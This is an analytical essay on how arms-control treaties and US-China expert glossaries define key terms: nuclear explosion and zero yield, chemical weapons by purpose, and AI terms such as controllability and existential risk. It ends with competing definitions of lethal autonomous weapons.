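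The State Department's analysis, *Article I*, explains that the United States decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and "probably would be problematic". According to Johnson, however, the United States, Russia, Britain and France avoided a definition early in the talks because an ambiguous text would leave them room for low-yield tests.

Negotiators adopted wording that Australia proposed in March 1995, which reused language from the partial test ban of 1963. At first it was compatible with almost anyone's threshold. Then President Chirac announced that France would resume testing in the Pacific, and protests and boycotts spread through several countries. In August a group of senior American scientists reported that explosions below a kiloton (1,000 tonnes) would do little to keep the US stockpile safe. China, according to the Acronym Institute, would not accept an American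 "zero" that allowed yields of up to four pounds, which left a choice between a true zero and a much higher limit. On 11 August 1995 President Clinton chose "a true zero yield ban" and endorsed the Australian text, which had not changed since March.

China was the last to insist on allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, which it said might one day help it reach energy and minerals. The treaty could have distinguished explosions by purpose. Most delegations rejected this because a peaceful device is essentially a bomb, and its designers learn much the same from exploding it whatever the purpose. The words "or any other nuclear explosion" therefore rule out peaceful explosions too. China settled for a clause that lets a review conference reconsider the question, but only by consensus, so any participating party can block it.

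### What is zero?

The treaty does not contain the phrase "zero yield". That understanding rests on what the five governments said during the negotiations. A French spokesman confirmed "zero" in an American radio interview on 9 August 1995, and the next day the French ambassador told the conference that France wanted a "truly comprehensive prohibition". Britain followed in September. In March 1996 China dropped the words "release of nuclear energy" from its own proposal because negotiators now seemed to agree that the Australian text meant zero. Russia accepted a ban "without any 'thresholds'" on 14 May 1996. When Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate, the accompanying report described a ban on every nuclear explosion, "however small" (U.S. Senate, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, 1997).

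These are unilateral statements that happen to agree. They are part of the negotiating record, but the five powers never turned them into an agreed statement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* argues that the public affirmations are enough to show that no differences of interpretation exist. When the State Department made a similar argument, the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, replied that a collection of quotations is not an agreement. It cited the 2009 report of a commission appointed by Congress. The commissioners were divided over whether to ratify the treaty, but all of them wanted the five powers to adopt a "clear and precise definition of banned and permitted test activity" before the Senate considered it again. Some thought that other countries might read the treaty as allowing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes.

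The critics' last point is weak, because a government that told the other delegations it accepted a ban without thresholds, and got a treaty in return, cannot plausibly claim later that 300 tonnes is allowed. They have a better case on the narrower question of what exactly has to be zero. The British statement ruled out any test explosion "involving any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small". According to the American analysis, however, Article I bans only explosions, and many activities release nuclear energy without being explosions, such as pulsed reactors, laser fusion and subcritical experiments on weapon materials.

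According to The Daily Signal, the State Department draws the line at a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives compress a little plutonium and some of its atoms split, but each splitting atom causes on average fewer than one more to split, so the reaction dies out. In a hydronuclear experiment, the kind the five powers had wanted to exempt, the reaction briefly sustains itself. This is a sensible physical boundary, but it is not in the treaty and does not cover fusion, so the American analysis treats laser fusion separately. It relies on a 1975 US statement that the energy released from a tiny fuel pellet is not an explosion if a vessel contains it without damage.

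Laser fusion experiments show why a numerical limit might have become outdated. In April 2025 a shot at the National Ignition Facility in California released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, equivalent to about 2 kilograms of TNT and slightly more than the 1.8-kilogram limit the United States had wanted for weapon experiments in 1994. A treaty that banned all nuclear releases above that limit would now need an amendment or an exception. The undefined word "explosion" has needed neither. It would also cover a new type of bomb, but it does not cover new ways of designing weapons without exploding anything. Indonesia proposed banning simulations and laboratory tests too, but the nuclear powers would not have signed such a treaty.

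### The accusations against Russia and China

In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had probably conducted very low-yield nuclear tests on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but the agency published no evidence. If the claim concerned yields of a few kilograms, satellites and seismometers could hardly have confirmed or refuted it, because subcritical experiments at the same site would look much the same from outside. The Arms Control Association suggested that American and Russian experts visit each other's test sites.

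The accusations have since become part of an argument for American testing. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Soon afterwards he said that Russia and China were testing in secret, which both denied. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the American tests would be "noncritical explosions". That phrase makes sense if a nuclear explosion requires a self-sustaining chain reaction, but a foreign government relying only on the treaty text could reasonably be unsure what the United States was planning.

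In February 2026 the American official Christopher Yeaw gave details in Geneva of an alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020 at Lop Nur, China's underground test site. Newsday reported that China denies the test took place. In July *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in China Daily, praised China for thirty years of restraint since it stopped testing in 1996. A week later Yeaw argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing on an "equal basis", according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026). An equal basis is hard to specify when China says it is not testing.

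The missing definition matters less to the Lop Nur accusation than to the Novaya Zemlya one. For Lop Nur, Yeaw cited an event that instruments had detected from outside. The dispute is over whether it was a nuclear explosion, which would violate zero yield under any reading. A definition might have helped with Novaya Zemlya, since the Americans and Russians could at least have agreed on which experiments they were arguing about.

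Washington also alleges that China hides its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2026), which maintains American warheads, announced on 30 September that it had detonated conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to the suspicions about China. Clinton conceded in 1997 that the treaty's monitors could miss some tests. He called it "effectively verifiable" because the United States would be able to tell whether others were conducting tests large enough to damage its security. Verification was therefore meant to catch only militarily significant tests, although the treaty bans nuclear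 explosions of any yield.

Nobody has the authority to settle a doubtful case. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia. Until they do, no one can use its short-notice inspections (Arms Control Association, 2025). Once the treaty is in force, a state could request an inspection based on data from the treaty's monitoring network, its own intelligence or both, according to the State Department's analysis of *Article IV*. But each party would still decide for itself whether another had complied.

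For now the two governments are discussing the matter directly. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of quiet talks between them. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by October the United States was pressing for reciprocal visits. Visits could establish facts that seismometers cannot. But the experts would first have to agree on which instrument readings count as an explosion, which would amount to writing the definition the negotiators left out.

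### Chlorine

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover substances that factories use every day. Article II counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this definition by purpose the general purpose criterion.

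The German army released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, and waterworks around the world use it to disinfect drinking water. Because chlorine is toxic, the definition covers it unless it is held for a peaceful purpose and in an amount consistent with that purpose. If a town's waterworks uses 50 tonnes a year and keeps 5 in store, that amount is plainly consistent with treating water. A store of 500 tonnes with no customer for it would not be, and the owner would have to explain it. Even a single cylinder of the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if soldiers take it from the plant to drop on a town.

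In January 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma, Syria, in April 2018, killing 43 people. The Syrian government denied it, but nobody needed to argue about whether chlorine was a prohibited chemical.

A definition by purpose handles new technology better than any list could. It already covers any poison invented next year, whatever its structure and however it is made. But inspectors cannot observe intentions, so they have to count drums, take samples, and compare what they find with the owner's explanation.

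### The schedules and Novichok

The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which give inspectors something they can check. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with little or no civilian use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, including an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks and dyes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was also used as a weapon in the First World War. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules. A factory must declare its output of scheduled chemicals above set amounts, which range from one kilogram for one chemical in Schedule 2 to 30 tonnes for those in Schedule 3.

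Unlike the weight threshold for heavy missiles, these amounts determine only who must report. Whether production is illegal depends on its purpose. A factory that makes 29 tonnes of phosgene has nothing to declare, but it is still forbidden to make any for use as a weapon. A badly chosen threshold therefore leaves a gap in reporting without making a weapon lawful. AI rules can use training compute in the same limited way, to identify which developers must report.

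The schedules stayed unchanged for more than two decades. They did not include the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Governments that knew about these agents had a reason to keep quiet, because listing a compound makes its identity public. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. The agent was already a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, but states had no duty to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

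The convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its schedules, so updating them does not require a full amendment that governments must ratify. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed one set of changes, and Russia proposed another. The member states adopted both by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. They added four entries to Schedule 1, some of which cover whole families of compounds, so a chemist cannot avoid the list by altering one part of the molecule.

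Less than three months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the schedules, despite their broad new entries. As before, the general purpose criterion covered the unlisted compound.

Defining chemical weapons by purpose causes its own disputes, and the worst has been over "law enforcement". In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of people, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as a police operation. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not define law enforcement, and member states argued for years over whether it covers such gases. In December 2021 they voted, over Russia's opposition, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.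 The decision did not persuade Russia, but it gave the other parties a shared interpretation without amending the treaty.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. No member asked for one in the convention's first quarter-century. Governments may have feared that an inspection that found nothing would clear the accused, or that the accused would demand one in return. Even so, the chemical treaty has a working inspectorate and a conference that can vote on doubtful cases, while no equivalent body under the test ban can yet rule on an accusation.

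### The case for leaving a term undefined

The best argument for leaving the test ban without a definition is that including one would probably have prevented a treaty. Five governments wanted five different limits, from 1.8 kilograms to about 500 tonnes, and the non-nuclear states would not accept any of them. The Australian text let each nuclear power give up its threshold without first negotiating a shared description of the work its laboratories would continue. Omitting a definition also protected secrets, because a precise list of permitted experiments would have revealed a good deal about how each country maintains its warheads.

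The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but since it opened for signature in 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, and none of them had signed it. The treaty's wording does not explain all of this restraint, because the end of the Cold War and better simulations also helped. The treaty's failure to enter into force is due more to the requirement that 44 named states ratify it than to its lack of a definition of a nuclear explosion. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and critics have since used the missing definition as an argument against trying again to ratify it.

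The lack of a shared definition causes problems mainly at the lowest yields, where the five nuclear-weapon states agree on the word "zero" but not on a definition, and outsiders can detect very little. This was tolerable while these governments gave each other the benefit of the doubt. Now that they don't, an American official can accuse a rival of breaking a rule that the two governments have never jointly written down, and can cite the accusation as a reason to prepare tests. The five could still follow the 2009 commission's advice and adopt a joint definition without reopening the treaty, but they would have to describe their own experiments to one another in more detail than they were willing to in 1995.

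## Glossaries written with China: nuclear terms and AI terms

The five recognised nuclear powers have agreed on definitions of many terms in a glossary that China coordinated, though they never jointly defined the more sensitive term "nuclear explosion". American and Chinese scientists had produced their own glossary earlier. Since 2019, experts from the two countries have also been comparing their terms for military AI, but each side has so far kept its own definitions.

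### A thousand nuclear terms

The scientists' glossary, the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, came from the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. The two groups had been meeting for almost 20 years, with interpreters and some bilingual members, but still found that they often understood terms differently. In April 2006 they concluded that a joint glossary was feasible, according to the glossary's preface.

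Ming-Shih Lu, retired from Brookhaven National Laboratory, chaired the five-member American team, which included Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on Chinese strategy. Eight of the ten Chinese members came from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, or from an affiliated institute in Beijing. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American warheads, paid for the American team's work.

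The Chinese team drew up the first list of terms. The two teams then exchanged drafts by e-mail, met in Beijing in September 2006 and March 2007, sent the text to reviewers in both countries, and settled the final list in November 2007. The Academies unveiled the glossary on 20 November 2008, as Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) reported. The Sichuan earthquake in May had delayed the glossary by two months because the Chinese publisher's printer was in Mianyang, a city in the earthquake zone.

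Most of the roughly 1,000 entries pair an English term with a Chinese one without defining either. The National Academies had planned to define only about 100. The teams wrote a definition when a term had one meaning in one language but several equivalents in the other. When a term had several meanings within one language, they listed the alternatives. "Nuclear weapon" needed four definitions, including one from NATO and one from the Russian government, according to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009).

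The teams borrowed most of their definitions. They preferred international documents, then official national ones, then reference works, and they marked each definition as quoted or modified. "Direct-use material" (直接使用材料), for example, is nuclear material that a state could make into a nuclear explosive without transmuting it or enriching it further. The definition comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors apply it in both countries' languages, so neither team had to accept the other's wording.

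The hardest entry was "assassin's mace", or shashou jian. American analysts use the phrase for a supposed Chinese strategy of defeating a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, especially in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese team first dismissed it as American jargon, and agreed to include it only after learning that former president Jiang Zemin had used it in a speech. The glossary defines it as a metal weapon thrown unexpectedly at an adversary and, metaphorically, as a special skill used at a critical moment. This definition is accurate for the Chinese phrase, but it leaves out the military strategy, which was why the Americans wanted the entry.

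Other entries record one side's political vocabulary. "Self-defensive nuclear strategy" is China's official description of its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. "Extended nuclear deterrence" has two definitions. In the first, a state threatens nuclear retaliation to protect its allies from nuclear attack. In the second, it makes the same threat to prevent a conventional attack, which implies a willingness to use nuclear weapons first. Printing both was sensible because an American official may mean either, and China's declared policy rules out the second.

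The teams left a pair of English and Chinese terms undefined when they saw little risk of misunderstanding. They underestimated that risk for "disarmament", which they paired with 裁军 (caijun) and did not explain. Caijun literally means cutting the armed forces, and Chinese newspapers use it for ordinary troop reductions, while many governments without nuclear weapons use "nuclear disarmament" to mean abolishing nuclear weapons. "Crisis stability" also has a Chinese equivalent but no definition.

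Even a joint definition can differ between the English and Chinese columns. The English entry for "dissuasion" describes it, "in current U.S. thinking", as persuading other powers not to start a competition in military capabilities. In the Chinese column, the United States persuades other major powers (大国) to give up (放弃) competing with it. The English definition concerns countries that have not yet begun to compete, while the Chinese more naturally describes countries that already are. The Chinese also names the United States as the competitor, which the English only implies. The difference is small and may only reflect a translator's effort to be clear, but it remained after reviewers in two countries had checked the text. If the text had been a treaty, a delegation checking that the two language versions matched would have had to send the discrepancy back to the negotiators.

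### Deterrence and weishe

威慑 (weishe) is the standard Chinese word for "deterrence", so a linguist comparing two texts would accept the pair, but Chinese military writers have often used weishe more broadly. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, gives it two functions, stopping an opponent from doing something and making an opponent do something.

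Western strategists usually call the second function "compellence", a word the American economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s. A state that threatens to strike if its neighbour's army crosses the border is practising deterrence. It is practising compellence if the army has already crossed and it begins bombing, promising to stop once the army withdraws.

The 2008 glossary distinguishes the two, pairing deterrence with weishe and compellence with 威逼 (weibi). The entry on deterrence refers the reader to the one on compellence, where a note explains that compellence aims to stop an action already under way, while deterrence aims to prevent a future one, a distinction the translations alone don't show.

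But the distinction is American. The definition of deterrence, "the prevention from action by fear of the consequences", comes word for word from the US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, and the entry on compellence quotes Schelling. The Chinese column translates these entries, so a Chinese reader can learn what an American official means by deterrence, but an American reader can't learn what a Chinese officer may mean by weishe. The teams could have added the wider sense as a second definition, as they did for other terms.

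Suppose the two governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons "only for deterrence", with weishe in the Chinese text. In English, the promise would rule out using a nuclear threat to force the other side to give up territory it already held. A Chinese reader who took weishe in its wider sense could think that threat was allowed. Each government could then believe it was keeping its word. Negotiators who noticed the problem before the signing could remove it by agreeing that weishe in this text does not include weibi.

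### The five nuclear powers' glossary

The scientists' glossary was not binding, and no government had adopted it. In 2011 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China (the P5) set up a working group to write an official one. China coordinated the work from 2012, and the five published a first edition in 2015. In January 2019 they met in Beijing and decided to write a second. According to the second edition's foreword (P5, 2022), their experts met three times in Beijing that year and once in London in February 2020, and finished the text in 2021. They worked by consensus, so any of the five could keep a term out. China submitted the new edition to the United Nations on 31 December 2021, in a P5 working paper (P5, 2021) for the next review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

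Each entry gives the same definition in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The English, French and Russian forewords mention 60 new terms, while the Chinese one gives 60 as the total number of entries. Both can be true if the second edition contains only new terms, as its length of fewer than 70 pages before the indexes suggests.

The choice of subjects shows what five rival governments could accept. The second edition has about 14 pages on IAEA safeguards, the inspections that check whether civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, and about seven on strategic policy and nuclear weapons together. Strategic policy has no entry for "deterrence" and only three entries in total: "de-target", "nuclear declaratory policy" and "positive security assurances".

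De-targeting missiles (不瞄准) means not aiming them at any state's territory in peacetime. The definition leaves out how quickly a crew could aim them again, though that speed determines how much de-targeting reduces the risk of war. "Nuclear declaratory policy" (核宣示政策) is the policy on nuclear forces that a state announces in public statements and documents. This definition covers both China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first and the American refusal to make such a promise, and is neutral between them.

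The technical entries are more useful. One defines "nuclear warhead dismantlement" as taking a warhead apart, including separating the high explosive from the nuclear material. The next defines "reentry vehicle", the part of a missile that survives the fall back through the atmosphere and carries the weapon to its target. English, Chinese and French have separate words for the warhead and the vehicle, but the Russian text uses боеголовка (boegolovka) in both entries. A Russian limit on boegolovki could therefore apply to either the warhead or the reentry vehicle. A negotiator with only a list of paired words might not notice this overlap, but it is easy to see when the definitions are printed side by side.

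The second edition also uses clearer Chinese than the scientists' 2008 glossary, whose title translates "nuclear security" as 核安全 (he anquan), the usual Chinese for nuclear safety. The P5 use 核安全 for safety, meaning the prevention of accidents, and 核安保 (he anbao) for security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage. Governments therefore had separate Chinese terms for nuclear safety and nuclear security well before they needed to make the same distinction for AI.

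According to its disclaimer, the glossary has no legal status, does not change the meaning of a term in any agreement or national law, and does not commit any country, even politically, to a position in later talks. A government that accepted a definition in the glossary may therefore propose a different one later. Under the Vienna Convention, negotiators could make a definition binding by copying it into a treaty or referring to it there.

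### Two glossaries for AI

At a forum in Beijing in July 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) agreed to start a Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts) on AI and national security. The talks began that October. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who leads the American team, recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025) that the participants soon found they lacked common definitions of the main terms.

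At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, the two teams discussed a first set of six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared definitions published by their governments' own agencies instead of looking for the "lowest common denominator" of a shared definition. In August 2024 each side released its own glossary, with the same headings.

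Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) has 26 entries and lists a working group of 14. Two members came from the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, and two were retired senior colonels. Brookings (2024) drew its definitions from government documents where it could, but stressed that none was official and that government policy would supersede them. Brookings added nine terms for AI risks and military crises in March 2025. It added "loss of control" in January 2026, a few weeks after Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) defined the term.

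The teams kept their definitions parallel mainly to find out what the other side meant. Dong Ting, a member of the Tsinghua group, said at the Brookings event that the two teams had used terms such as "meaningful human control" to map how their technological traditions and security cultures differed. A negotiated compromise would have hidden those differences, much as the agreed entry on "assassin's mace" hid the strategy that worried the Americans. The teams also had no power to change their governments' definitions, so joint wording might have misled readers about both governments' official policies.

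Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue at Brookings, said that early on each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. The memos showed each team that the other understood the dangers. This matters because a side that believes the other does not understand them has a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up. Meserole considered the memos among the most valuable things the dialogue produced, though he was judging his own project.

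Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wanted to go beyond parallel definitions. She cited the P5 glossary as an encouraging precedent and asked why China and the United States could not reach some consensus on a joint one. She noted that the five governments had needed ten years to finish theirs. A parallel glossary is much faster to produce, but it does not give delegations wording they could put into an agreement.

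### Where the AI definitions differ

Sometimes one language has no matching concept. For "chain of command", the Tsinghua group offers "command relationship" as the closest Chinese term. Brookings defines a "decision point" as a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The nearest Chinese concept the Tsinghua group could find is decision-making, in which a commander receives an order from above, works out the superior's intentions, judges the situation and decides what the troops will do. Before the two governments could agree to have a human present at every "decision point", they would need to settle whether the term meant a moment or a whole process.

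The definitions of AI also differ. Brookings uses a 2018 Pentagon definition, the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. The Tsinghua group uses a Chinese standards paper from the same year, which covers the "theories, methods, technologies and application systems" that use digital computers to simulate and extend human intelligence. The Chinese definition includes the research field as well as the machines, so a treaty promise to restrict or share "AI" would cover scientific theories under the Chinese definition but not under the American one. A weakness of the American definition is that it could cover fewer tasks as the technology improves, because people may stop thinking of a task as one that normally requires human intelligence once machines do it routinely.

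The two sides come closer on "controllability", but they divide the subject differently. Brookings defines it as the ability to understand, regulate and manage how an AI system makes decisions and what it produces, and puts the ability to switch off a misbehaving system under a separate term, "governability". The Tsinghua group treats "controllability" as another name for human control, which includes the power to suspend or terminate the system and a requirement that a human bear final responsibility. If the two governments promised to keep military AI "controllable", the Chinese text would therefore require an off switch and a responsible person, but an American official could read the English text as requiring neither. Both governments might well accept all of these duties, but the agreement would have to spell them out.

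Brookings defines "strategic stability" as an impermanent condition in which neither actor has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. During the Cold War, American strategists usually meant that neither side could gain by using nuclear weapons first, and often added that neither had a reason to build more of them. The Brookings definition covers force of any kind, so if a government saw an advantage in seizing a disputed reef, stability would be absent even if neither side had a reason to use nuclear weapons. The definition also leaves out the arms race. Two countries could be building weapons as fast as possible and still be strategically stable, as long as neither had an incentive to attack.

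### One fifth of the people, half of the infrastructure

The American definitions of catastrophic and existential risk contain numbers, which is unusual for these glossaries. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, whether or not permanently. The definition of existential risk applies the same criteria to the whole world.

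The Brookings definition of "existential risk" sets a far lower threshold than the one philosophers and AI researchers normally use, which is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. An event that permanently harmed one fifth of the world's population, or more than 1.6 billion people, would qualify even if nobody died. So would a failure that put half of the world's infrastructure out of use for a day, even if engineers restored all of it by the next morning.

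Whether an event counts as a catastrophic risk depends heavily on the size of the country. The population threshold is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China, but only about 2,000 in Tuvalu. A pandemic that killed 60 million Americans would count as catastrophic only if it also disabled half of the country's infrastructure or made half of its land unlivable. The definition needs more work because it could exclude that pandemic but include, under the infrastructure test, the power cut of 28 April 2025, which stopped trains, traffic lights and card payments across most of Spain and Portugal for hours.

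Setting the threshold below extinction is defensible. Officials who plan for military crises have little use for a category that contains only the end of humanity, and any government would want to discuss an event that permanently harmed 1.6 billion people. Percentages also translate without loss of meaning. But they measure damage after an event, whereas a weight limit on missiles applied to existing objects that both sides could assess. No comparable measurement of an AI system shows whether it might harm one fifth of a population. The definitions also do not specify how likely the event must be, so a one-in-a-billion chance counts as an existential risk just as a 50% chance does. The figures could help experts sort scenarios by severity, but they could not serve as a test of compliance.

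The two sides have not agreed on the American percentages. At the Munich meeting of February 2025, they proposed 20 risk terms and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Its public summary mentions the Chinese definitions but does not include them, and does not indicate that the Chinese experts accepted the American thresholds.

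Chinese participants also have reservations about how Americans frame the subject. Dong's *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of AI?") argued that uncertainty about AI has turned risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship". In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it, while China describes AI safety as a global public good. Dong is right that a choice of terms can favour one side, but that does not mean the risks are invented, and China's preferred phrase serves Chinese interests just as well.

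### Did the glossaries help?

Disarmament campaigners and some governments without nuclear weapons have criticised the P5 glossary as a substitute for disarmament. The five states gave them grounds for this by submitting it to the NPT review conference as "an important step" in carrying out Action 5 of a plan agreed in 2010. In Action 5, the nuclear powers had promised faster progress towards disarmament through several measures, including cutting the world's total stockpile and increasing transparency and mutual confidence. A glossary arguably contributes only to transparency and confidence, and China was enlarging its arsenal while it coordinated the work.

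It is much harder to show that the glossary displaced anything. The second edition took a few experts, four meetings and some correspondence. Governments that refused to cut their arsenals had strategic reasons, and would hardly have changed their minds if the working group had never met. The criticism is fair when governments present a glossary as progress on disarmament, but it is a weak argument against writing one.

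The evidence that glossaries helped later talks comes mostly from people who worked on or funded them. Raymond Jeanloz, who chaired the American committee behind the 2008 glossary, called the process "enormously useful" because the Chinese explanations had revealed ambiguities in the translations. The National Academies say that their joint work led to the P5 glossary, which is plausible, since China took part in the first project and coordinated the second. Xiao Qian then cited the P5 glossary as an encouragement for the AI project. The clearest result of each nuclear glossary has therefore been work on another glossary. Eighteen years after the first one, the United States and China still have no treaty limiting their nuclear weapons.

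In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the AI dialogue, told the Brookings audience that this came from the publication of a "common glossary". The two AI glossaries are not shared, and the order of events does not support his claim either. Brookings had reported earlier in 2024, before either glossary appeared, that the two teams already agreed on human control of nuclear launches. Kahl said only that the agreement had emerged in the talks and that the presidents later endorsed the same principle. The dialogue may have helped to prepare the statement, but there is little reason to think the definitions did.

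A better argument for the work on terms is that it kept people talking. Dong said it gave the two sides "conceptual meeting points" when substantive dialogue between China and the United States was becoming harder. The meetings have continued. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* that the Tsinghua centre met Brookings in Munich again in February 2026 and discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals.

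The 2008 glossary pairs "decoupled underground nuclear explosion" with 解耦的地下核爆炸, so specialists in both countries had matching terms for that kind of test long before Washington accused Beijing of hiding one at Lop Nur. The shared term has not helped settle whether the test took place.

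## Human control of weapons: the UN talks and the leaders' statements

The American and Chinese glossaries define "controllability" differently, and the two governments have long had the same problem with human control of weapons. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which are, very roughly, weapons that select what to attack without a person's approval. The talks are held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The convention has five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a sixth protocol.

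### One drone, two definitions

In April 2018 China told the group that a weapon must have all of five characteristics to count as a lethal autonomous weapon. *China's position on autonomous weapons* lists them in full. The weapon carries enough explosive to kill. It acts without human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task", and nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets. It also learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

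Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, pointed out that the paper did not repeat China's 2016 support for a binding protocol. But a few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would cover only their use, so countries could still develop and stockpile them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank.

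The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it last updated in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by its operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026) contrasts such weapons with human-supervised ones, which an operator can halt. But the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the Geneva group, expressly includes supervised weapons in the definition, and the 2023 directive still includes them.

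A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a crew sends one to search 50 square kilometres for tanks. It selects and attacks a tank without the crew's approval, but they can call it back until the final dive. Under the Pentagon's definition, this is an autonomous weapon because after launch it can select and engage a target with no further human input. It is still autonomous if the crew can recall it, but it is classed as supervised.

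The munition is not a lethal autonomous weapon under China's 2018 test, which requires a weapon to meet all five conditions. It is lethal, and whether it lacks human control while a crew is watching is arguable. But it fails the other three conditions, because the crew can stop it, it attacks only tanks, and its software does not change in flight. Removing the recall link would not change the result, because the munition would still fail the last two.

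It is hard to think of a weapon that would meet all of China's criteria for a ban. No commander wants a machine that nobody can stop, that attacks regardless of the target and that develops abilities nobody predicted. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China and other countries would therefore give up almost nothing by banning such weapons.

The American definition can be broad partly because Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before the armed forces field them, so a broad definition mostly creates more reviews. China wrote its definition for talks about a possible ban, under which its army might have to give up every weapon the definition covered. The United States, which opposes a ban, might have wanted a much narrower definition if a ban had been based on it.

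The United States has a better argument against China's fifth condition. It opposes definitions based on levels of autonomy or technical criteria because progress in the field may make such definitions obsolete. A test of whether a weapon learns is a technical criterion. The phrase "beyond human expectations" also depends on what the weapon's designers expected, which an inspector could hardly measure.

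### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the five characteristics that had defined the whole subject in 2018 to identify only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states could ban as they had banned blinding lasers. "Acceptable" ones may have a high degree of autonomy but are "always under human control". By this China meant that people can use them reliably, suspend them at any time, and comply with the laws of war when using them. Each country would choose its own measures for regulating them. The recallable munition, which was outside the 2018 definition, therefore became an acceptable autonomous weapon in 2022.

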